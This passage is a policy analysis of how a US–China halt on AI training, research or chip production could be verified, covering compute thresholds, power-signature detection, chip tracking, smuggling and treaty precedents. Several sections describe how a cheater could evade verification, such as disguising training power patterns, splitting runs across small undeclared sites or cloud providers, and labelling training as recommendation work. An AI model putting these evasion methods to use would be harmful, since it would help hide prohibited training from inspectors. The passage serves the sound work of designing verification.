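Two governments that feared a race enough to stop would each still want to verify that the other had stopped. A halt has one advantage over a safety standard here, because breaking it means doing something prohibited, such as running thousands of chips for weeks, which uses electricity, gives off heat and takes staff. Poor work is enough to breach a safety standard, so inspectors who watched a company run every test it had promised would still have to decide whether the tests were any good.

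*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors assess using physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. No measurement yet shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Verifying a limit on training is fairly close to the nuclear case, but verifying a ban on research is not, because somebody has to decide whether a piece of code is forbidden research or ordinary engineering.

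Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verifiers would have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in a known or hidden data centre. After interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that states could eventually do both. For now, they expect that a determined government could get around the methods that use chips or sensors. Progress may be slow, since IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology, and calls even that count optimistic.

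### How big a banned run would be

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is more realistic. At that rate, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and ten chips reach 10^22 FLOP in the same time.

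*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what sites of different sizes would look like from outside. The table combines those descriptions with this calculation.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | What someone would see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
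| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | 0.016 MW | Probably nothing unusual |

Small violations of the draft's limit would therefore be hard to detect. A thousand chips would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, which many companies could afford, and the building would look ordinary. But a single secret run of 10^24 FLOP would probably produce a weaker model than the best ones anybody can already download. To surpass the best models from before the halt, a cheater would need far more compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for nine and a half months, and a site of that size is much harder to hide.

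Other drafts set the limit for a ban higher. The four drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Even 100,000 chips would need nine and a half months to reach 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit is easier to verify, but the highest of these allows developers a thousand times more training than the lowest.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

A halt would probably begin with each government listing its data centres and the chips in them. The lists alone wouldn't expose cheating, but inspectors would know which sites to visit, and any large group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation in itself. The lists would also show each government where the other's computing sites are, including military ones. The two governments could exchange lists as soon as they were willing.

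Inspections could start nearly as soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips, install cameras and return to check that no chips have been removed. The inspectors would learn something about the site's layout and equipment, but not what the chips were doing.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could reply from another place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this would work.

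Switching a chip off is the surest way to show that it isn't training. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors do this with chips whose work they can't verify, and then keep checking that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutting down a whole site as the reliable last resort. Shutting chips down is thus easier to verify than stopping only training, but people would also lose the use of today's AI. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI could "become a euphemism for pausing it".

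### Telling training from ordinary use

Most of the technical work aims to prove that chips aren't training anything while letting them keep serving customers. Power use helps distinguish the two activities. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Customers' requests arrive at random, so serving them doesn't produce this regular pattern.

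Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter outside the building could detect the rhythm of AI training in the power it draws. This rhythm drifts in real training, for instance when one slow chip delays the rest, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases where no training was taking place. The meter had to take only two readings a second.

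They then tried eight ways of disguising the run. The only one that worked was to vary greatly how much work the chips did between pauses. This hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with one false alarm per thousand. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If that also held for a large run, the 29 days would become 56 to 106.

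These are very good results, but they come from simulated power data rather than a real data centre, and other machines that work in cycles can cause false alarms. A bigger problem is that a 1,000-chip run could be a small part of a data centre's computing. In the simulation, the training run that inspectors are looking for uses nine tenths of the computing power, and smaller training runs count as background. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1,000-chip run would use about 1 per cent. To detect it, inspectors would probably need a meter on each row or rack of servers, which is more equipment to install and protect, though power readings would still reveal far less than inspecting the software.

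Measurements at the chip are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power ten million times a second. They could tell training from customer use and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. The step in which training adjusts the model's numbers was especially easy to recognise. They also tried four ways of disguising the work, and Kimpson and colleagues report that the method withstands many such tricks but not all. However, nobody is likely to put a probe like this on every chip in a large data centre.

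Another approach is to make large-scale training impossible. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers, which send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, so under the strictest limit the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need additional checks.

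The most thorough option is a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with, and its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, IFP still described all such technology as immature. The processor would also put the verifier's equipment very close to the developer's secrets, so both governments would have to examine it before either trusted it.

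### Re-running samples of declared work

A data centre could keep a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors would pick entries at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. A developer that recorded a training run as customer service would be caught if inspectors picked one of the false entries.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains why inspectors can check a large log by sampling relatively few entries. For a given share of false entries, the chance of finding one depends on the number of samples and hardly on the size of the log. If a share p of the entries is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1 per cent false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance, whether the log has a million entries or a billion. With 0.1 per cent false,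 inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

An honest operator can still fail the comparison because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips change the order depending on how busy they are. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues note in *Hawkeye* (2026) that these differences can build up over a training run and leave inspectors with a different model. A repeat of customer work can match to the last digit if the operator records the exact type of chip, the software and the model. Where operators use a mixture of chips and software, *DiFR* (2025) predicts that inspectors will need statistical tests that allow small differences.

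The method misses any work that the operator left out of the log. To rule this out, inspectors would have to show that the recorded work accounts for nearly all of the time the chips were available. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the banned run needs about 700,000 of them, so an accounting error of 1 per cent would be enough to hide it. Getting the error below 1 per cent would be hard because chips break down, wait for data and run at different speeds.

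Re-running work also exposes the model's weights and customers' requests, since both must be on the inspectors' computer. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both governments trust "a tall order". A standards agreement would also need similar tools, to show that the model a company sells is the one that passed its review. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that could run a jointly approved test without showing either side the other's secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a serious attack by a government.

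### Finding what nobody declared

Inspectors can only monitor data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first enforcement task to become impossible as a limit on compute is lowered. One researcher's test with satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit, because between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, but so do millions of other commercial customers.

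Tracing chips through sales records works better. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but placed only 15 per cent in particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The 1,000-chip training run would need about a thousandth of those. They don't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government disguised its sites, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their figures come from public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

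Intelligence agencies already exist and can monitor a halt without the other government's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit sources, and trace payments for chips. IFP thinks they would have to do much of the verification if the two governments made a deal soon. But they can be badly wrong, as American and British agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and Beijing would have no reason to accept an accusation on Washington's word.

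Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also start immediately. American financial regulators pay people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and have paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers' families.

How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a hidden project employs 200 people, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent. That is about the chance of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable in Gan's main example. With 20 people, it is only 4 per cent. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, which would probably be easier for China's government than for America's.

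Interviewers can catch engineers in contradictions, but they can also draw out trade secrets. As a safeguard, an official from the engineer's own country could oversee the interview. That would protect the engineer from abuse, but few engineers would admit to a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials.

### Better methods and scattered sites

A fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, work that took 1,000 chips one month when the agreement began would take 333 chips after one year, 111 after two, 37 after three and 12 after four. The draft lets anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them, so before the end of the fourth year an owner could legally use undeclared chips to do in a month what the agreement was meant to prevent. An owner willing to run the 16 chips for a year could start such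 a run about 18 months after the agreement began.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would extend it to smaller buildings and more owners. Scher and colleagues warn that inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers. They doubt this is possible and would consider it wrong.

A cheater could also spread training across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes distributed training as one organisation coordinating several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips, as they did for the model INTELLECT-1. A secret state project would presumably be distributed, because a government wouldn't want outside contributors to know about it.

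The 1,000 chips would fit into 63 sites of up to 16 chips each, none of which the owner would have to declare. Satellites and electricity records would be nearly useless for finding them. The sites would still have to exchange updates. For a model with 90 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, sending one complete update takes four hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Ordinary training exchanges updates about once a second, so the project would need methods that do it far less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

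*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the strictest case: sites with at most 16 H100s, home-quality internet, a two-year time limit, and a government that searches internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat. Splitting up the work makes a project harder to see but leaves other traces, because somebody has to obtain 1,000 chips, keep 63 sites running, and repeatedly send very large files between the same addresses. Each extra site may also need another person who could reveal the project. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, since spreading chips across sites doesn't change who bought them.

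A project could also rent chips and split a training run among several cloud companies so that no part is large enough to report. The companies could detect this by combining their customer records, but they would have to reveal their customers to competitors and governments.

### Looking for banned research

A ban on research would slow the discovery of better methods, but it is harder to verify than a limit on training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is the most detailed attempt so far. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, lists 28 measures without settling which research a government should ban. Between them, inspectors would look for signs such as these:

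- training code that uses a new and relevant method
- a model that scores better on tests without any permitted explanation
- chips whose power and memory use suggests a series of experiments
- AI systems whose written work is about improving AI
- hiring or chip rentals that suggest a secret project

The most promising way to detect secret research is for inspectors at big data centres to read the code for every training run and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. A secret team might test its ideas on a few hidden chips, but it would want a big data centre to make full use of those ideas, and most big data centres would be under inspection. An automated system could do most of the reading and report only suspicious passages, which would protect trade secrets as long as nobody tricked the system. The method fails if the team also has a large hidden data centre.

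Monitoring computing power would detect only some AI research. One study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days, and no known method would reliably find them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers therefore need more chips to confirm that an idea is valuable, which makes them easier to detect.

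The shortage of experts also helps, since inspectors would have fewer people to monitor. Inspectors could also work full time inside the main companies, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Most people would obey a law that threatened them with prison, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

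That would add a good deal of time. As a rough illustration, suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effort. With a tenth of the effort, it would take about 12 years, rather than just under four, before 16 undeclared chips could do in a month what 1,000 do now. With a hundredth, it would take nearly 38 years. But secret government programmes might not shrink like this, and Washington and Beijing would worry about those most.

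Automated research removes much of this advantage. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs chips but few human experts who might report it or defect. The project with 200 employees might manage with 20. IFP notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation could arrive by 2028, so the easiest checks on a research ban might work well for only a few years. However, Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

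If models that can do this research already exist when a halt begins, inspectors also have to monitor what people use them for. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two methods, checking for forbidden requests and restricting chips to approved models, and concludes that containing dangerous models might be prohibitively difficult. Both methods work only on chips that inspectors know about, and using a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

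### What inspectors counted under three treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that verifiers of both nuclear and AI agreements have to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track items that also have peaceful uses. The paper adds that as long as governments treat AI as a minor security problem, they will probably accept less costly inspections for it.

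The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Finding one missile was enough to prove a violation, because none were allowed. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched, and inspectors could visit listed bases at short notice. For thirteen years American inspectors also kept a constant watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The factory still made the permitted SS-25 missile, which had a stage that looked almost the same from the outside as a stage of the banned SS-20, so the Americans X-rayed missiles as they left.

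Data centre inspectors would have a harder version of this problem. An SS-25 missile was still an SS-25 after it left the factory, but the same chip can process customers' queries in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, so a single inspection would prove very little about how it is used.

The INF Treaty also shows how slow the response to a suspected violation can be. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia was testing a banned cruise missile by about 2008, but the US didn't publicly accuse it until 2014 and didn't leave the treaty until 2019. In Gan's main example, the response window starts at 12 months.

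The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor of 2010, New START, limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to check numbers. Under New START, each side declared its missiles and their locations, gave each missile an identification number, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the hosts kept under covers to hide their design. The closest equivalent for AI is a power meter outside a data centre, which would let inspectors measure electricity use without seeing the work being done inside.

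New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads meant much the same in 2020 as in 2011, because warheads had not become rapidly easier to make. A fixed limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, would weaken quickly, because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about ninefold every two years. A banned training run would also be harder to detect than warhead production, since it uses the same chips and buildings as ordinary business, while warheads require large and unusual factories.

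The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better match in this respect because it covers ordinary industry. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year has to declare it, and inspectors can visit the larger plants, examine their records and take samples. Under an AI agreement, inspections would similarly cover large users and leave small ones alone. By 2023 the convention's inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

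The convention has done worse with undeclared chemicals. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but a UN-backed investigation later concluded that its government had used sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has done so, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return. An AI halt would depend much more on such inspections, because a country needs tonnes of chemical weapons to fight a war with them, but it needs to train a dangerous model only once and can then copy it.

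### What each agreement would need

| Agreement | What inspectors have to establish | How ready the methods are |
|---|---|---|
| Standards agreement | The company ran the tests it promised | Visits and records could work now, with access |
| | The model in use is the one that passed | Re-running samples works under controlled conditions; protected test systems may not withstand a government |
| | The safety case is sound | Experts have to judge it; no measurement settles the question |
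| Training halt | Declared chips aren't doing banned training | Counting and switching off could start now; power meters have passed only simulated tests; secure processors are immature |
| | No large group of chips is missing from the list | Satellites mostly find undisguised sites of 10,000 chips or more; smaller or disguised ones depend on sales records, informers and spies |
| Research halt | Known researchers and companies have stopped | Interviews and resident inspectors could start now; automated code review needs a way to prove that it is complete |
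| | No secret team is working | Whistleblowers and spies only, and less reliable as AI replaces staff; nothing finds an eight-chip experiment |
| | AI systems aren't doing the research | Companies can already screen requests on their own systems, but can't yet prove to outsiders that they screen all of them |

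## Whether a halt or cap on AI chips could hold

Almost every check on AI training depends on knowing where the chips are, so governments might do better to limit the chips themselves. New AI chips come from a few very large factories, which are far easier to find than a group of 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. But most of those factories are in places that are not part of the US–China talks, and the factories have already shipped millions of chips.

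### Four ways to limit chips

Governments could stop making AI chips, cap production, freeze designs so that new chips are no better than today's, or let production grow while recording every chip. These measures would have very different effects, though people often confuse them. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. The table shows how much computing power the world would have after three years under each measure, if that growth would otherwise continue. For illustration, it assumes that better designs account for a factor of 1.4 a year and that the rest comes from selling more chips, and it ignores chips that wear out.

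| Measure | World compute after three years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Stop production | 1 |
| Cap the total computing power of new chips at today's yearly rate | 3.7 |
| Cap the number of new chips at today's rate, but let designs improve | 5.7 |
| Freeze designs, but let the number grow | 8.4 |
| Record every chip, with no limit | 15.6 |

Only a halt on AI chips, rather than a cap, would keep compute from growing, and that growth would shorten the time an AI halt stays useful. A cap on the number of chips is much looser than a cap on their computing power, because designers would put more computing power into each chip.

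Both the draft by Scher and colleagues and Plan A would require recording. The variant of Plan A that allows few new data centres is in effect a cap, and only the proposal to dismantle the chip supply would stop production. None of these proposals consists of a design freeze alone, though American export controls come close to imposing one on China.

Even a complete halt on chip production would have to allow replacements, because chips fail and today's AI could stay in use only if they were replaced. If 5 per cent of 20 million chips failed each year, the allowance would be a million chips a year. Inspectors would have to see each failed chip destroyed before its replacement left the factory, or either country could use the allowance to increase its total.

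### From the lithography machine to the data centre

| Step | Main companies | Governments with authority over them |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other equipment and chemicals | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Applied Materials | Japan, US |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom; Huawei | US; China |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung; SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea; China |
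| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, US |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle; Alibaba | US; China; the countries where the sites are |

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Nvidia's H200 and newer Blackwell chips both use TSMC's 4-nanometre process, according to the Institute for Progress. That process needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, and it sells about fifty a year. Each wafer spends roughly three months in the factory while other machines build up its layers. Packaging joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it working. Other companies build the packages into servers and ship them to data centres.

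Washington could stop much of this alone. It can forbid Nvidia to order chips, and its export rules reach foreign factories that use American technology. But a halt would last only if nobody else made the chips instead. If American designers stopped, Samsung could make AI chips for a designer in another country, using Korean memory and Dutch and Japanese machines. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of equipment to China since 2023, and Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes American rules of that year as an apparent attempt to match theirs. A chip halt would require a much larger sacrifice from both countries, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would also lose sales to American and Taiwanese customers. South Korea would have to restrict its memory makers during a boom.

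Taiwan would be the hardest to include. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, and many Taiwanese think other countries' dependence on those chips helps protect the island. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. There are ways around this. Taiwan and China both belong to APEC, for example, where Taiwan uses the name Chinese Taipei. But an agreement would also require inspections of TSMC's factories. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse Chinese inspectors, and Beijing would be reluctant to rely on American ones. The United States and China would probably need inspectors from a neutral country or an international body, who would have access to closely guarded trade secrets.

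### How many chips each country has

Analysts compare stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That implies a world total of about 20 million at the time of Epoch AI's count. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the total, or at least 14 million, although some of their data centres are abroad.

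ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The estimate adds up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and what Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. In a second ChinaTalk article, another analyst estimated how much compute China's AI work needs and arrived at 2.8 million. The analyst admits that this method involved a lot of guessing, so the close match may be partly luck.

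These counts go out of date quickly. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that US production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. A B300 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so that one year's output would equal nearly 16 million H100s, almost as many as the earlier count's total.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 by the same estimate, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, including chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made HBM, it could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through the end of 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is also stuck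 at an older 7-nanometre process because it can't buy the best equipment. Each Chinese chip does much less work than one of Nvidia's, so Chinese suppliers look stronger when chips are simply counted. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by a data company, says that 41 per cent of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025 were domestic.

### What inspectors could count

An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars, uses as much electricity as a town and depends on ASML's engineers to keep its machines running, so neither country could build one in secret. Restarting an idle factory would also be hard to hide, because its suppliers and hundreds of staff would have to come back.

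A factory that is allowed to run is much harder to police than one that is shut, because the production lines that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Each wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. Making 100,000 of them for a secret project would take around 1,700 wafers, before allowing for defective chips. A factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month starts that many in half a day. Inspectors would therefore need the factory's own records and some way to tell whether anyone had altered them.

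Memory provides a second check. An H100 needs five stacks of HBM, so the secret project would also have to obtain 500,000 stacks of a memory that phones and laptops don't use. Inspectors could compare the number of processors TSMC reports with the number of stacks the Korean and American memory makers report. A cheater would have to falsify matching records in at least two countries. The check works less well in China, where a government that wanted to cheat would have authority over both the processor factory and the memory factory.

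Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Suppose 660,000 of today's 20 million H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent, are missing. If total compute grows as it does in the last row of the first table, their share will fall to 0.2 per cent after three years, but there will still be 660,000 of them. Scher and colleagues also expect voluntary declarations to fail, since each government would assume that the other was holding some chips back.

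Ordinary chips are even harder to control. A top gaming card can do arithmetic perhaps a fifth to a third as fast as an H100, though it has much less memory and slower connections to other cards. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to gamers. Including them in a halt would affect millions of households, but exempting them would give designers a reason to make gaming cards better at AI.

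Chip designers have exploited this kind of threshold before. The 2022 US export rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on that version. In 2023 the US switched to a measure of performance density and required advance notice for some chips just below the threshold. Under a shared cap, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on every such correction.

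### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI added up known cases from indictments and investigative reporting, which came to nearly 300,000, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. It is 90 per cent confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That range spans about 1.3 million chips, so the estimate could miss a stock many times larger than the 100,000 hidden chips that one of Plan A's writers worries could be decisive if both countries had given up the rest.

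A second method is to compare customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 for an H100, the $3.2 billion gap is roughly the cost of 100,000 chips. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, anyone can make this comparison without permission from either government.

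Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators he believed that smugglers were taking servers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that Nvidia has developed technology to detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and the board later reinstated him. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

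Smuggled chips would complicate even an agreement that only recorded each country's chips. A Chinese company that declared them would be admitting to buying contraband, and might expose its suppliers to prosecution in the US. Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty, which would be awkward for members of Congress now demanding a crackdown. Beijing would also worry about the count of American chips. Most of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, so Chinese inspectors would depend on records from Google, Broadcom and TSMC.

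### What a freeze would cost each side

American companies would lose most from a stop. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. At that rate, a three-year stop would cost Nvidia about $1.3 trillion in data-centre sales, before counting any growth. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would also lose many of their most profitable orders. Companies that already own chips and rent out computing might do well, because computing would become scarce. A cap at today's level would prevent growth but preserve current sales, and recording chips would cost very little.

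China would lose less money than the United States, but a halt would block more of what its government is trying to build. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that China was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". If both countries had to stop at their current levels, Huawei would remain a small producer of chips that trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and China would have agreed by treaty to a shortage that American controls helped create.

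Beijing would much prefer a design freeze that set a common ceiling. Neither country could make a chip better than the best of 2026, but China could keep improving until it reached that level. Feith puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's and says the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind through 2030, so it might reach the ceiling around 2030. Washington would dislike a common ceiling because it would be agreeing to roughly when its lead in chip design would end.

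Beijing could also accept a standstill in return for a larger share of existing compute. If American companies hold 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2.8 million, the Americans would have to hand over 2.8 million to cut the ratio from five to one to two to one. At 2025 prices, these would cost about $88 billion, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter. The US could afford the payment, but few politicians would want to defend it, and more compute in China would also shorten the time Americans would have to respond to cheating.

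The naval treaty of 1922 is a partial precedent for a halt or cap on AI chips. The main naval powers stopped building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, limited new ones to 35,000 tons and capped each fleet. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the US each had. In return, they promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which mattered more to Japan's security than a few extra ships. The deal held for about 14 years, but the navies put their effort into large cruisers, whose numbers it didn't limit. Japanese officers also resented the ratio, and in 1934 their government gave notice that it would withdraw. A chip treaty could go wrong in similar ways if designers turned to unregulated chips, or if China came to see its share as a humiliation.

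Beijing's equivalent of the island promise would probably be access to chip-making equipment, because it has shown limited interest in buying American chips. The US licensed some sales of the H200 to China in 2026, but the Chinese government restricted purchases, according to an Nvidia filing described in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip there. The H200 is still useful, since 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters relied mainly on its generation in December 2025, so Beijing turned down a good deal of compute, apparently to protect the market for its own chipmakers.

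### Export controls as a one-sided cap

Talks about a chip cap would have to cover export controls, which Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander would keep out of safety talks. The controls already limit China's access to chips, so Beijing would first ask what happens to them.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*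 (2026). That many H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 39 days.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator can't escape the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, and that exporters should keep records of who owns a data centre's customers. The rule applies to chips already in place if an operator later starts serving Chinese companies. Washington has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

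Together, these measures begin a chip register by collecting some of the information a shared agreement would need about who owns and uses large groups of chips. But they give Beijing no information about American data centres, and they depend on foreign operators who may not want to help. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that foreign governments and industry groups were already wary of a bill in Congress that would give the US similar powers over cloud computing. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, so an operator might describe other training as recommendation work.

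China's response was sharp but has so far been mostly verbal. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted. Beijing has carried out such a threat before. In September 2025 the US extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures under a truce that now runs to 10 January 2027. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire in late November.

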